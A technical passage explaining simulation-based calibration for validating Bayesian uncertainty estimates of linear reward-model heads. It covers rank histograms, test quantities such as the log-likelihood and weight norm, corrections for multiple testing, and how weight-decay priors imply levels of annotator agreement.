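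The proof needs a rule for ties. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2023) choose the rank at random among the tied positions. Ties between contrasts are rare, but if a held-out pair contains two identical responses, the true contrast and every draw are 0. Counting the draws strictly below the truth would then give a rank of 0 every time, even for a perfect posterior.

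Uniform ranks imply correct coverage at many levels. With L = 99 there are 100 possible ranks. The truth lies between the 5th and 95th smallest draws when its rank is from 5 to 94. These are 90 of the 100 ranks, so the interval should have 90% coverage. Similarly, ranks from 25 to 74 give a 50% interval. *Validation of Software for Bayesian Models Using Posterior Quantiles* (Cook, Gelman and Rubin, 2006) describes the usual coverage check as a special case that tests only whether the truth falls inside one interval.

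Checking coverage alone can miss errors. If the true value falls above a 90% interval in 10% of simulations and never falls below it, coverage is exactly 90%, but the posterior is shifted. *Generative Modeling* (2025) gives an example in which a neural network approximates the posterior of an Ebola model, tested on 2,000 simulations. Coverage was near nominal, and the average rank of one parameter was 254 out of 500, close to the expected 250. But a test for uniform ranks gave a p-value of 0.014 for that parameter.

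### The procedure for a linear reward head

SBC for a linear reward head keeps the real prompts, responses, and features, and replaces the human labels with simulated ones. Cook and colleagues likewise hold fixed everything that isn't random in the model, including the sample size and the predictors in a regression.

For comparison i, dᵢ denotes the features of the first response minus those of the second, where the order of the responses doesn't depend on which one people preferred. d* denotes the same difference for a held-out pair.

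1. Draw weights θ̃ from the prior, which is normal with mean zero and covariance λ⁻¹I. (The result can depend heavily on this prior.)
2. For each comparison, simulate a label in which the first response wins with probability σ(θ̃ᵀdᵢ).
3. Refit the head to the simulated labels with the same code and settings as for real labels. This gives θ_MAP and the Hessian H.
4. Draw L values of the held-out contrast from the approximate posterior, which is normal with mean θ_MAPᵀd* and variance d*ᵀH⁻¹d*.
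5. Count how many of these values are below the true contrast, θ̃ᵀd*. The count is the rank.
6. Repeat the first five steps N times and plot a histogram of the N ranks.

The order of the responses is easy to get wrong. Preference data sets usually store each pair as a preferred response and a rejected one, and the fitting code subtracts the second from the first. After step 2, the simulated winner must go in the preferred position. If the code keeps the stored order, it refits the head to the human labels every time, and the posterior does not depend on θ̃.

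In one repetition of the earlier example, with 20 comparisons, a feature difference of 1 and a standard normal prior, suppose step 1 draws a true contrast of 0.6. The first response then wins each comparison with probability 0.65. If it wins 15, the Laplace approximation has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.44, and about 26 of 99 draws from it fall below 0.6. If the code drops the weights from the Hessian, the standard deviation is 0.22 and only about 10 draws fall below 0.6. A correct posterior gives every rank equally often, so neither rank would be surprising by itself, and the error becomes visible only over many repetitions.

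Because the approximation here is Gaussian, steps 4 and 5 can also use a formula. The standard normal distribution function, evaluated at (true contrast − posterior mean) / posterior standard deviation, gives the exact share of the posterior below the true contrast. These shares should be uniform between 0 and 1.

Each refit can also supply ranks for many held-out pairs, but those ranks share θ̃ and the simulated labels, so they aren't independent. With 400 refits and 100 pairs, a pooled histogram of 40,000 ranks would look much more precise than it is. Separate histograms for a few pairs are easier to interpret.

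The procedure works for any method that produces posterior draws. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) describes it using two models, one that generates the data and an approximation fitted to those data. If the two models are the same and the fit is exact, the ranks are uniform. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) applies SBC to a softmax model of choices made by language models, which has the same form as Bradley-Terry when there are two options. Across 999 simulated data sets, the ranks of the model's individual parameters were uniform, which is good evidence against many kinds of coding error.

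Talts and colleagues stress that SBC tests only the computation. The simulated annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, whatever real annotators do.

### Reading the histogram

Departures from a flat histogram tend to have one of a few shapes:

| Histogram of ranks | Where the truth falls | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Equally often in every position | No error detected for this contrast |
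| U-shaped | Too often near or beyond the extreme draws | Posterior too narrow |
| ∩-shaped | Too often among the middle draws | Posterior too wide |
| Falling from left to right | Too often below most draws | Posterior shifted upwards |
| Rising from left to right | Too often above most draws | Posterior shifted downwards |
| Spikes at the two ends only | Too often below or above every draw | Correlated posterior draws |

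If the code drops the weights from the Hessian, the approximate posterior has roughly the right mean and half the right standard deviation. When the mean is right and the standard deviation is exactly half, the nominal lower 5% tail begins 1.645 approximate standard deviations below the mean, or 0.82 correct ones. About 20.5% of true values fall below that point and another 20.5% fall in the upper tail, so a nominal 90% interval has 59% coverage. A nominal 50% interval has 26% coverage.

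With 400 refits and 20 bins, a correct posterior puts about 20 ranks in each bin. The posterior with half the correct width produces a clearly uneven histogram, with about 82 ranks in each end bin, 22 in each bin next to those, and only 10 in each of the two middle bins.

A U shape can also come from a misplaced posterior mean, even when the reported variance is correct. Suppose a method has the correct variance in the one-measurement example but shrinks its estimates too much, placing the posterior mean at a quarter of the measurement instead of half. Large positive true values then rank too high and large negative ones too low, and about 7% of true values fall in each 5% tail. The intervals are too narrow for the method's errors, but correcting the Hessian wouldn't fix them.

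Swapped labels can also produce a U shape. In the same example, a program that reverses the sign of the measurement puts its posterior mean at −y/2 but still reports the correct variance. About 23% of true values then fall in each 5% tail, so SBC detects the error. The average of these wrong posteriors over many data sets is still exactly the prior, as it would be for correct ones, so comparing that average with the prior would miss the error. Modrák and colleagues show that the two checks are different, although some researchers have described SBC as a check that the average posterior equals the prior.

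A sloped histogram is less likely for a reward contrast, because the model is symmetric in the two responses. If every weight changes sign and every label flips, the probabilities stay the same, so any fitting method that preserves this symmetry gives a symmetric histogram. A slope suggests that some part of the code treats the first response differently from the second.

A histogram can be flat even when the posterior is wrong. For example, a method that always returns the prior produces a flat histogram for every contrast. Test quantities that combine parameters with data can detect this error.

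### Bands and bins

Random variation makes the histogram uneven even when the posterior is correct. Talts and colleagues therefore draw a band from the 0.5th to the 99.5th percentile of the binomial distribution for a single bin. With 400 refits and 20 bins, the band runs from 10 to 32 refits per bin. Because the band applies to each bin separately, a correct posterior still has about a 15% chance of at least one of the 20 bars falling outside it. One bar just outside the band is therefore only weak evidence of miscalibration, but a high bar at each end is much stronger evidence.

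The band is also too wide to reveal small errors. If the posterior standard deviation is 10% too small, each end bin should contain about 28 of the 400 ranks, which is inside the band. The number of refits to run depends on how small an error matters.

Talts and colleagues recommend about 20 refits per bin and choosing L so that L + 1 is divisible by the number of bins. With 20 bins, L = 99 puts five possible ranks in each bin, whereas L = 100 leaves one bin with six. They suggest 1,023 draws instead of 1,000 because 1,024 ranks can be halved repeatedly into coarser bins. The expected count per bin is the number of refits divided by the number of bins. With 20 bins, that would be 10 for the 200 simulations in one example from Stan's *Simulation-Based Calibration* guide. For L = 999 and 20 bins, the guide gives the expected count as 50, which is actually the number of possible ranks in each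 bin.

The choice of bins can affect the result. Säilynoja, Bürkner and Vehtari (2021), in *Graphical Test for Discrete Uniformity and its Applications in Goodness of Fit*, show a sample of 250 values that stays inside the band with 20 bins and leaves it with 50. They recommend plotting the cumulative share of ranks minus the share expected under uniformity. The band for this plot is simultaneous, meaning it contains the entire curve for about 95% of correct posteriors. If a posterior has half the correct width, the curve is 15.5 percentage points above zero at the 5% mark, returns to zero in the middle, and is 15.5 points below zero at the 95% mark.

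Talts and colleagues found a small error with this plot when they tested integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA), a fast method based on Laplace approximations, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya. With 1,000 simulated data sets, every bar of the histogram was inside the band, but the cumulative plot showed slightly too many low ranks. They attributed the bias to the small number of positive cases, since binomial data with low expected counts contain little information. They considered the approximation good for Kenya, where prevalence was about 5.4%, but inappropriate for a country where it was 0.1%. Comparison labels are also binomial data, so a Laplace approximation for a reward head could have a similar bias if one response almost always wins.

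SBC revealed a much larger error in an automated form of variational inference, tested on 10,000 data sets simulated from a simple linear regression. The draws for the slope were far too low. The exact posterior in that regression is Gaussian, and the best approximation by independent Gaussians has the same means, so the error probably came from the optimiser rather than the choice of approximating family.

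### Correlated draws and small ensembles

The uniform-rank theorem assumes independent posterior draws. Laplace and variational approximations provide them directly, but Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) explores the posterior in small random steps, so each draw resembles the ones before it. If a chain of 1,000 draws contains about as much information as ten independent ones, the draws cluster, and the true value falls below or above all 1,000 far more often than the 2 times in 1,001 that the theorem predicts. This produces the spikes at the ends of the histogram.

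The remedy is thinning, which keeps only draws at regular intervals. The effective sample size is the number of draws divided by 1 + 2Σρₘ, where ρₘ is the correlation between draws m steps apart. If 4,000 draws have an effective sample size of 400, the tester keeps every tenth draw. Talts and colleagues run the chain for longer if the effective sample size is smaller than L, and they thin according to the smallest effective sample size when several quantities share one chain.

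Ensembles have the opposite limitation, in that they have few members. With eight members, the truth can have only nine ranks. Even if the members were perfect posterior draws, the interval from the lowest to the highest would contain the truth only 78% of the time (7 in 9), so the ranks can't test a 95% interval. With 20 members the figure is about 90%. Using the ensemble's mean and standard deviation instead introduces another error, because eight values estimate the mean and the width only roughly. For eight independent draws from an exact Gaussian posterior, the mean plus or minus 1.96 sample standard deviations has about 89% coverage rather than 95%.

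### From quantiles to ranks

Geweke's *Getting it right* (2004) introduced an earlier test that compares two ways of simulating parameters and data together. One draws parameters from the prior and then data from the model. The other alternates between the posterior program being tested and the data simulator. If the program is correct, averages from the two simulations should agree. Geweke used the test to find errors in two published articles. The test needs only one long run, but, as Cook and colleagues point out, the tester has to modify the program to accept new data at every step. The alternating simulation can also converge slowly because the parameters and the data are strongly correlated.

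Cook and colleagues avoided both difficulties by simulating many data sets and leaving the program unchanged. For each data set, they computed the share of posterior draws below the true parameter value and converted it to a normal score. They then compared the sum of the squared scores with a chi-squared distribution. With 20 data sets and 5,000 draws for each, the test clearly detected the error in a program that used the total sample size instead of the size of one group.

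However, their theorem makes the shares uniform only as the number of draws goes to infinity. With a finite number, the true value sometimes falls below or above every draw, which makes the normal score infinite. For a correct program with L independent draws, this has probability 2/(L + 1) for each data set. The chance of it happening at least once in their 20 simulations would have been less than 1% for any one parameter, but with 1,000 data sets and 1,000 draws each, it should happen about twice.

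Histograms of the shares were misleading too. With 1,000 draws, a share can take 1,001 values. If bins are 0.005 wide and include their upper edges, the first bin holds six of these values and every other bin holds five, which creates a false spike at zero. In the forum thread *Cook et al spike at 0*, developers of Stan reproduced the spikes without running Stan, by rounding simulated random numbers and imitating a small effective sample size. In the blog post *better check yo self wreck yo self* (2018), one of the developers of SBC recalls that the older method kept giving bad results on models that the team knew worked.

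Talts and colleagues replaced the shares with integer ranks, which are exactly uniform for any number of independent draws, and thinned the MCMC output. On a linear regression that Stan fits very accurately, the ranks gave a flat histogram, whereas the 2006 method had given a badly uneven one.

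## What the check can miss and how to choose test quantities

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) ranks one number at a time, called the test quantity. So far the test quantity has been a reward contrast, but the choice of quantity largely determines which errors SBC can detect.

### Fits that ignore the data

If a fitting program ignores the labels and returns draws from the prior, it still passes SBC for any quantity that depends only on the parameters, such as a contrast, a single weight or the length of the weight vector. Running more simulations won't reveal the fault, because the true parameters and the draws all come from the prior.

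Modrák and colleagues solve this by letting the test quantity depend on the data too. Their main recommendation is the log-likelihood, which for a reward head is

ℓ(θ) = Σ log σ(θᵀΔzᵢ),

where Δzᵢ is the features of the simulated winner minus those of the loser. The tester computes ℓ for the true weights and for each posterior draw, using the same simulated labels, and ranks the results. A correct posterior still gives uniform ranks. But if the draws come from the prior, the truth tends to fit the labels better than they do. In the earlier example of a contrast measured once, the true contrast has a higher likelihood than 70% of prior draws on average, when it should be 50%. With a hundred measurements the figure is 96%.

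A program may also lose only part of the data, for example by skipping one file of comparisons. Modrák and colleagues tested this on a normal model with two parameters. When the program ignored one of three observations, the log-likelihood revealed the problem reliably after about 20 simulated data sets. When it ignored one of 20, the discrepancy was still small after 1,000 data sets, but the likelihood of the missing observation alone revealed the problem fairly quickly. For a reward model, computing the log-likelihood of each file of comparisons as well as the total would therefore make sense.

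### Errors that cancel

SBC averages over simulated data sets, so if a posterior is too high for some and too low for others, the errors can cancel and leave a flat histogram. For this reason, *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) describes calibration tests as necessary but not sufficient, even for a model with one parameter. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) respond in *Posterior SBC* by running the check only in the region the observed data support, a method covered in the next section.

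Modrák and colleagues built a posterior with cancelling errors. Its ranks were too low when the average of the data was positive and too high otherwise. The individual parameters passed SBC, but the absolute value of a parameter soon failed, and the log-likelihood failed after many more simulations. Modrák and colleagues found it hard to think of a coding mistake that would produce such a posterior, and they consider the problem mostly theoretical.

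However, simply leaving out the prior has this effect in the one-measurement example. The correct posterior after a measurement y has mean y/2 and variance 1/2, while a program that omits the prior gives mean y and variance 1. If y is 2, the program's draws centre on 2 instead of 1, and if y is −2, the error is equally large in the other direction. Over all data sets, the program's mean differs from the true contrast by the measurement error, which has variance 1, the same variance the program gives. The ranks of the contrast are therefore uniform.

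The log-likelihood doesn't detect this mistake either, because it depends only on the distance between θ and y. Over all data sets, that distance has the same distribution for the truth as for the program's draws. The absolute value of the contrast does detect it, since the truth is smaller in absolute value than about 70% of the draws. A program that returns the prior passes the check on the absolute value but fails it on the log-likelihood. This example won't match a logistic reward head exactly, but it suggests testing the size of the weights as well as the log-likelihood.

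A tester could also look for cancelling errors by grouping the simulations by some feature of the data and plotting the ranks for each group, but this leaves fewer simulations in each group and requires more tests. Modrák and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the test quantity in one group, so that the errors add up instead of cancelling. If we reverse the contrast in the example whenever y is negative, the true value exceeds a third of the draws on average when the program omits the prior, and two-thirds when it returns the prior. For a reward model, a tester could always subtract the reward of the response that the refitted model ranks lower from the reward of the one it ranks higher. Those contrasts matter most in practice, because training pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model prefers.

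### A quantity that detects every error

Modrák and colleagues prove that for any incorrect posterior, some data-dependent quantity will fail SBC given enough simulations. The quantity is the density ratio, which is the correct posterior density at θ divided by the approximate one. Where this ratio is high, the approximation has too little probability, so the true θ lands there more often than draws from the approximation do. The true θ therefore tends to have a higher ratio than the draws for every data set where the posterior is wrong, and the errors can't cancel across data sets.

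Calculating the ratio requires the correct posterior density, and people use an approximation because they don't have that density. The theorem still helps in choosing test quantities. If a program returns the prior instead of the posterior, the density ratio is proportional to the likelihood, and if it omits the prior, the ratio is proportional to the prior density. The log-likelihood and the log prior are therefore the ideal test quantities for these two mistakes.

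For a linear reward head with a Laplace approximation, it is possible to rank the ratio itself. The unknown part of the correct density is a constant that depends only on the data, so it multiplies the ratio for the truth and for every draw equally and can't change the rank. Apart from such constants, the log of the ratio is

ℓ(θ) − (λ/2)‖θ‖² + ½(θ − θ_MAP)ᵀH(θ − θ_MAP).

If the code uses the unweighted matrix V for its intervals, V replaces H here. The likelihood in this formula should come from the simulator's code, because the ratio may hide any error that the likelihood shares with the fitting code. Ensembles and dropout supply draws without a density, so this option isn't available for them.

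Random tie-breaking, described earlier for identical responses, also lets the tester check yes-or-no quantities, such as whether the first response has the higher reward. Suppose the answer is yes for the simulated weights and for 90 out of 99 draws. Nine draws then rank below the truth and 90 tie with it, so the tester picks a rank from 9 to 99 at random. Over many simulations, this tests the posterior probability that one response is better than the other.

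### Testing many weights together

Correct intervals for each weight don't guarantee correct intervals for contrasts. In the earlier two-weight example, every training pair had a feature difference of (1, 1), which gives the weights a posterior correlation of −0.8. Suppose the posterior is Gaussian and a method gets each weight's mean and variance right but ignores the correlation. Both weights pass SBC, but a nominal 95% interval has only 86% coverage for a pair with feature difference (1, −1), and is more than twice as wide as it should be for a pair like those in training. Modrák and colleagues found the same pattern with two correlated normal parameters. The individual parameters passed, but their sum, difference and product failed, and the log-likelihood was the first to show a serious discrepancy.

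Strong correlation between parameters isn't a sign of miscalibration on its own. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* reports two strongly correlated parameters that the data revealed little about, and points out that such a posterior can still be exactly calibrated.

**Highest-density regions.** A highest-density region is the smallest region that contains a stated share of the approximate posterior. Its expected coverage is how often it contains the whole true parameter vector, averaged over simulated truths and data sets. *Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* shows that this is a rank test with the approximate density as the test quantity. The truth is inside the 95% region if at least 5% of the draws have a lower density than the truth. For a Laplace approximation, one can instead compute (θ̃ − θ_MAP)ᵀH(θ̃ − θ_MAP),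 which should follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight.

With 512 weights, this test is very sensitive to an error that all directions share. If every posterior standard deviation is 10% too small, an interval for a single contrast still has 92% coverage, but the joint 95% region has only about 4%. The test is much less sensitive to errors in opposite directions. If the true variance is 20% larger than reported in half of the directions and 20% smaller in the other half, the joint region has almost 95% coverage. A failure doesn't show which weights are responsible. Using the prior in place of the posterior would also pass the test.

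In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) used expected coverage to test neural posterior estimators, which are networks trained on simulated data to output a posterior, and several related methods. They tried the methods on seven problems, including models of epidemics and colliding black holes, with between 1,024 and 131,072 training simulations. Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence was usually worse with few simulations, but using many didn't guarantee adequate coverage. Ensembles of five networks trained on the same data consistently had higher coverage than the average single network, although some were still overconfident.

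These problems had at most three parameters, and the methods differ from those used for reward heads, so the size of the errors may not carry over. But the study is good evidence that approximate posteriors from widely used software need testing. Hermans and colleagues also argue that intervals that are too wide do less harm than ones that are too narrow, since they don't wrongly exclude plausible values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, recommends focusing on avoiding overconfidence because perfect approximations are unattainable. This seems right for a reward penalty, which is too small when the intervals are too narrow. However, very wide intervals would make the penalty suppress good responses too.

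**Random reference points.** *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a joint test that needs only posterior draws. In Tests of Accuracy with Random Points (TARP), the tester picks a reference point in parameter space and computes the share of draws that are closer to it than the truth is. This share should be uniform over repeated simulations. In one experiment, the posterior means had a bias designed to leave the coverage of highest-density regions unchanged, and TARP detected it. In another, on posteriors for 256-pixel images of galaxies, an exact method passed and a slightly biased one failed with 500 simulations.

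Lemos and colleagues prove that a continuous posterior must be exact if it passes the check for every way of choosing the reference point from the data. In practice, a tester uses only one way, and the result can depend on which. In their experiment, a program that returned the prior passed with reference points chosen independently of the data but failed with points placed near the first observation.

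For a reward model, distance in weight space is a poor choice because it gives directions in which real responses hardly ever vary the same importance as all others. It would be better to compute the contrasts on a fixed set of held-out pairs and measure the distance between the resulting lists.

### Classifiers and local checks

The test quantity can be learned by training a classifier to tell true parameters from posterior draws, given the simulated data, as Yao and Domke (2023) do in *Discriminative Calibration*. If the posterior is exact, no classifier can do better than chance on new simulations. The best possible classifier depends on the density ratio, so training one is an attempt to learn the quantity in Modrák and colleagues' theorem. The learning is easier if the classifier's inputs include the log-likelihood and the log of the approximate density.

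In an experiment with 16 normally distributed parameters, Yao and Domke introduced small errors in the posterior means or covariance. Their classifier detected these more often than separate rank tests with a correction for multiple testing, and sometimes did as well as rank tests that used ten times as many simulations. The test's false-alarm rate is correct even if the classifier is poor, but a poor classifier may miss real errors. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) points out that scoring the classifier by counting its correct guesses discards information about how confident it was. A score also doesn't show the direction of an error. Hermans and colleagues give an example in which an overconfident posterior and a conservative one are equally easy to distinguish from the true posterior.

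Yao and Domke's test still averages over data sets. Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, train a classifier on many simulated data sets and then examine its predictions for a single data set. If the posterior for that data set is correct, the classifier should give every draw a probability of one half. In a four-parameter model of brain signals, SBC on each parameter detected no error, but highest-density regions showed that the joint posterior was inaccurate. The local test also showed that the errors were largest when one parameter was near the edge of its prior range.

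This test would be hard to use on a reward model. Linhart and colleagues trained the classifier on 10,000 simulated data sets, and a reward model would have to be refit for each one. The classifier would also need a summary of thousands of labels as input. Even with eight-dimensional data, the local test probably missed errors on one benchmark. As the posterior estimator was trained further, the test's measure of error fell much faster than a measure based on the true posterior.

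### A set of quantities for reward models

Modrák and colleagues recommend testing the individual parameters, the joint likelihood and a few quantities related to the model's purpose. Individual weights mean little in a reward model, so contrasts should replace them. A reasonable set is five contrasts on ordinary held-out pairs, five on pairs with an unusual response, the log-likelihood and the norm of the weights.

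Contrasts on ordinary held-out pairs test the intervals that people will use most. They should cover both evenly matched and lopsided pairs, because some errors, such as omitting the weights from the Hessian, vary with the size of the contrast. (For a probe, the equivalent is its output on held-out inputs.)

Unusual responses need separate contrasts because an error in their rewards may barely affect ordinary pairs. In the two-weight example, the overconfidence appeared only in the direction that the training pairs didn't cover. Good candidates are very long or repetitive responses and the outputs of a language model already tuned against the reward. With a linear head, one can also look for pairs with feature difference d whose reward difference has a posterior variance, dᵀH⁻¹d, close to its prior value, ‖d‖²/λ, so the comparisons provided little information about them. The tester should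 choose the pairs before running SBC. These contrasts can't reveal a problem with frozen features because the simulated truth uses the same features as the fit.

The log-likelihood detects lost data and many errors in the correlations between weights. It also combines all the weights in one test, which Säilynoja and colleagues recommend when a model has too many parameters to examine separately.

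The norm ‖θ‖ helps detect mistakes in the prior. With a normal prior centred on zero, the log prior is a constant minus (λ/2)‖θ‖², so ranking by the norm gives the reverse of ranking by the log prior. Modrák and colleagues tested a model from a Stan user forum that had a mistake in the formula for converting one set of parameters into another. The log prior revealed the mistake as quickly as the most affected individual parameter did, while the log-likelihood took much longer. The norm is especially sensitive when there are many weights. Suppose a head has 512 weights, the comparisons provide little information about most of them, and the fit uses a prior variance 20% too large. The true norm is then smaller than the norms of about 98% of the draws on average, although a nominal 95% interval for a contrast has close to 97% coverage.

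Both the log-likelihood and the norm also make sense for networks with hidden layers, because swapping two hidden units changes neither of them.

### The cost of many tests

Each extra test quantity requires little computation, because all of them can use the same refits, but it adds another chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level, a correct posterior fails at least one of them 46% of the time.

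The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, but it also makes the tests miss more real errors. Suppose an error affects one quantity, and a single test at the 5% level would detect it 80% of the time. If the test statistic is roughly normal, the correction reduces that rate to just under 50% with 12 quantities, and to about 14% with one test for each of 512 weights. Testing a short list of quantities chosen in advance is therefore better than testing every weight.

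The quantities here are related because they share the same simulated weights and labels, which makes the correction stricter than necessary. Modrák and colleagues found that related quantities often deviate from uniformity to a similar degree, so they consider the correction less urgent in practice. A tester can also treat a first failure as provisional and run new simulations to test only the quantity that failed. A false alarm is unlikely to recur, and the second test needs no correction if it involves just one quantity.

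## The prior that generates the simulated data

Even with well-chosen test quantities, simulation-based calibration (SBC) tests posteriors only on the kinds of data set that the prior tends to produce. Drawing weights from the prior and then labels from the model gives the prior predictive distribution. A flat histogram of ranks is evidence that the posteriors are right on average over that distribution. *GenSBI* (2026), which presents a software package for simulation-based inference, notes that SBC cannot guarantee a correct posterior for any specific observation. A reward-model developer has one data set of human labels. If the simulated labels look nothing like those, SBC reveals little about the intervals that the developer will use.

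### What weight decay implies about preferences

The normal prior on a reward head's weights, with precision λ, acts as a squared penalty on them, which developers know as weight decay. They usually choose its strength to make the model predict well, and few would describe it as a belief about human preferences. But SBC draws the simulated annotators' preferences from this prior, so there it has to serve as such a belief.

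Under the prior, the contrast for a pair with feature difference d has a standard deviation of ‖d‖/√λ. With λ = 1 and ‖d‖ = 10, the standard deviation is 10. A preference probability of 95% corresponds to a contrast of 2.94, so about 77% of simulated pairs have a preference probability above 95% or below 5%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of λ, and how often two independent labels for the same pair would agree.

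| λ, if ‖d‖ = 10 | Standard deviation of the contrast | Pairs with a preference above 95% or below 5% | Agreement between two labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.3% | 59% |
| 25 | 2 | 14% | 70% |
| 4 | 5 | 56% | 85% |
| 1 | 10 | 77% | 92% |

People agree with each other, and even with their own earlier choices, much less than 92% of the time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same response in 68% of them. That rate corresponds to a contrast standard deviation of just under 2, but the rate has a standard error of about five percentage points because there were so few comparisons.

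Agreement between different people is harder to compare with the table, because many data sets allow ties and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time, counting a tie as a label. On the 2,885 items where the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. If all four labels came independently from the same preferences, that figure would be about 1.5% with a contrast standard deviation of 10 and about 11% with one of 2. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators with four labels to choose from all agreed on 39% of items. With a standard deviation of 10 and no ties, three labels would all agree 88% of the time.

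Some priors that look harmless are even more extreme. Suppose a developer rescales each of the 4,096 features in LLaMA 7B to have variance 1, and two responses have unrelated features. The feature difference then has a length of about 90, so with λ = 1 about 97% of pairs have a preference above 95% or below 5%. Getting the contrast's standard deviation down to 2 would take a λ of about 2,000. (Responses to the same prompt share many features, so real differences are shorter.)

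The result of SBC can depend on the prior, as in the case of the Laplace approximation for a single contrast with 20 comparisons. If the contrast has a prior standard deviation of 2, all 20 labels agree in about 13% of simulated data sets, and nominal 95% intervals have about 94% coverage. If the standard deviation is 10, all 20 labels agree in nearly three-quarters of the data sets, and coverage falls to roughly 80%. After 20 wins out of 20, the exact posterior has a long upper tail, since a contrast of 20 explains the labels as well as a contrast of 6 does. The symmetric Gaussian misses much of that tail. A tester who used the wider prior might reject the Laplace approximation because it works badly for annotators who hardly ever disagree.

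The discrepancy in *RewardUQ*'s equations, described earlier, matters here too. A λ of 0.01 could mean a prior precision of either 0.01 or 620. For a feature difference of length 10, the contrast then has a standard deviation of either 100 or 0.4, and two labels for the same pair would agree either 99% or 52% of the time. Neither resembles human data, but the narrow prior makes intervals on real data far less reliable. Suppose true contrasts have a standard deviation of 2 and we measure each once with normal error of standard deviation 1. The exact posterior's 95% intervals then cover the true contrast 95% of the time under the wide prior but only 33% under the narrow one, which pulls nearly every estimate close to zero.

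### Setting the prior through the preferences it implies

*Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (Bürkner, Schmitt and Radev, 2025) describes a general way to check a prior. The analyst chooses an easily interpreted summary of the data, decides which values would be plausible, and simulates data from the prior to see whether the summary falls among them. The analyst can also work in reverse, adjusting the prior until the simulated summaries match what experts expect. Either approach could be applied to a reward head.

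1. Compute the feature differences for a few hundred pairs, which requires no labels.
2. Choose a plausible range for the agreement between two labels, such as 65% to 75%, based on other preference data.
3. For a candidate λ, draw many weight vectors from the prior, compute the preference probability p for each pair, and average p² + (1 − p)². This is the probability that two labels agree.
4. Increase λ if the average is too high, decrease it if the average is too low, and repeat.

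A range is better than a single target because agreement depends on how people do the labelling. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), the share of comparisons without disagreement among expert annotators rose from 63% to 75% after the researchers improved the instructions.

A prior can match the agreement rate and still be unrealistic. Suppose one direction in feature space tracks response length and accounts for 80% of the squared norm of a typical feature difference. It then accounts for 80% of the prior variance of the contrast, so most simulated annotators choose mainly by length, half preferring long responses and half short ones. Reading the responses that a few random weight vectors rank highest should reveal this problem. Rescaling the features, or giving that direction a higher prior precision, would reduce the influence of length.

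The usual prior also implies that people agree more about pairs whose features differ more, which isn't obviously true. Jha found that the expert and crowd majorities differed on 48% of items when the two language models being compared were close in quality and on 51% when they were far apart. A difference in quality isn't the same as distance in feature space, but it would be sensible to check whether agreement in real data rises with ‖d‖.

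The refits have to use the same prior as the simulation. If a tester simulates from a realistic prior but leaves the old weight decay in the fitting code, even an exact posterior will usually give uneven ranks. Changing the prior in both places also changes the reward model itself, so the developer should check that it still predicts well. For a probe, a wide prior may be realistic, because some properties, such as whether a text is in French, are rarely in doubt.

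### Choosing λ from the same labels

The coverage guarantee assumes that the prior doesn't depend on the labels. Developers who tune λ on the labels use them twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. This is common. Yang and colleagues tuned λ after training in their work on Laplace-LoRA, and *RewardUQ* searches over regularisation strengths on the training and validation parts of one data set.

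The one-measurement example, in which the prior and the error both have variance 1, gives an extreme case. Suppose we don't know the prior variance and choose the value that makes the measurement y most probable. That value is y² − 1, or zero if y² is less than 1. In 52% of simulated data sets, y² is less than 1, so the fitted prior variance is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point that misses the true value.

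When 100 such contrasts share one prior variance, the estimate of that variance is much better, and coverage is about 94.2%. The harm therefore depends on the number of well-measured contrasts per tuned hyperparameter. It may be very small for a reward head with tens of thousands of comparisons and one λ. Tuning a separate penalty for each layer or group of features is riskier, particularly if the comparisons barely constrain some of them. There don't seem to be published measurements of this harm for reward heads.

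SBC won't reveal the problem if the tester tunes λ once on the real labels and then keeps it fixed, because the simulations leave out the tuning step. To include it, the tester can draw a new λ from a plausible range in every repetition, simulate weights and labels, and rerun the tuning as part of the refit. Choosing λ from other preference data is a simpler way to avoid the problem. A full Bayesian treatment would give λ its own prior and average over its posterior.

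### Posterior SBC

Even when the prior is realistic, many of the reward functions drawn from it to simulate data are implausible given the real labels. Posterior SBC, a method from Säilynoja and colleagues, concentrates on the plausible ones by using the posterior given the real labels as the prior for the check. For a reward head, the method has six steps.

1. Fit the head to the real labels to get the approximate posterior.
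2. Draw weights θ̃ from that posterior. These are the simulated truth.
3. Simulate a new label for each training pair, with the first response winning with probability σ(θ̃ᵀdᵢ).
4. Refit the head to the real and simulated labels together, under the original prior.
5. Draw L values of a held-out contrast from the new posterior, and count how many are below the true contrast, θ̃ᵀd*.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times and plot the ranks.

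The ranks should be uniform because Bayesian updating gives the same answer whether the labels arrive together or in two batches. The posterior from the real labels acts as the prior for the simulated ones:

p(θ | real, simulated) ∝ p(simulated | θ) p(θ | real).

In the example with 15 wins out of 20 and a standard normal prior, the first posterior has mean 0.88 and standard deviation 0.44. Suppose step 2 draws a true contrast of 1.2, and the first response wins 14 of the 20 simulated comparisons. Refitting to all 40 labels, 29 of them wins, gives a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.33. About 84 of 99 draws from the new posterior fall below 1.2.

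Posterior SBC can detect errors even though the truths come from the posterior under test. Suppose the code drops the weights from the Hessian. When drawing the truth, it then treats the real labels as more informative than they are, but the refit still gives them their ordinary influence on the mean. This mismatch is visible in the ranks, and nominal 95% intervals would have about 78% coverage.

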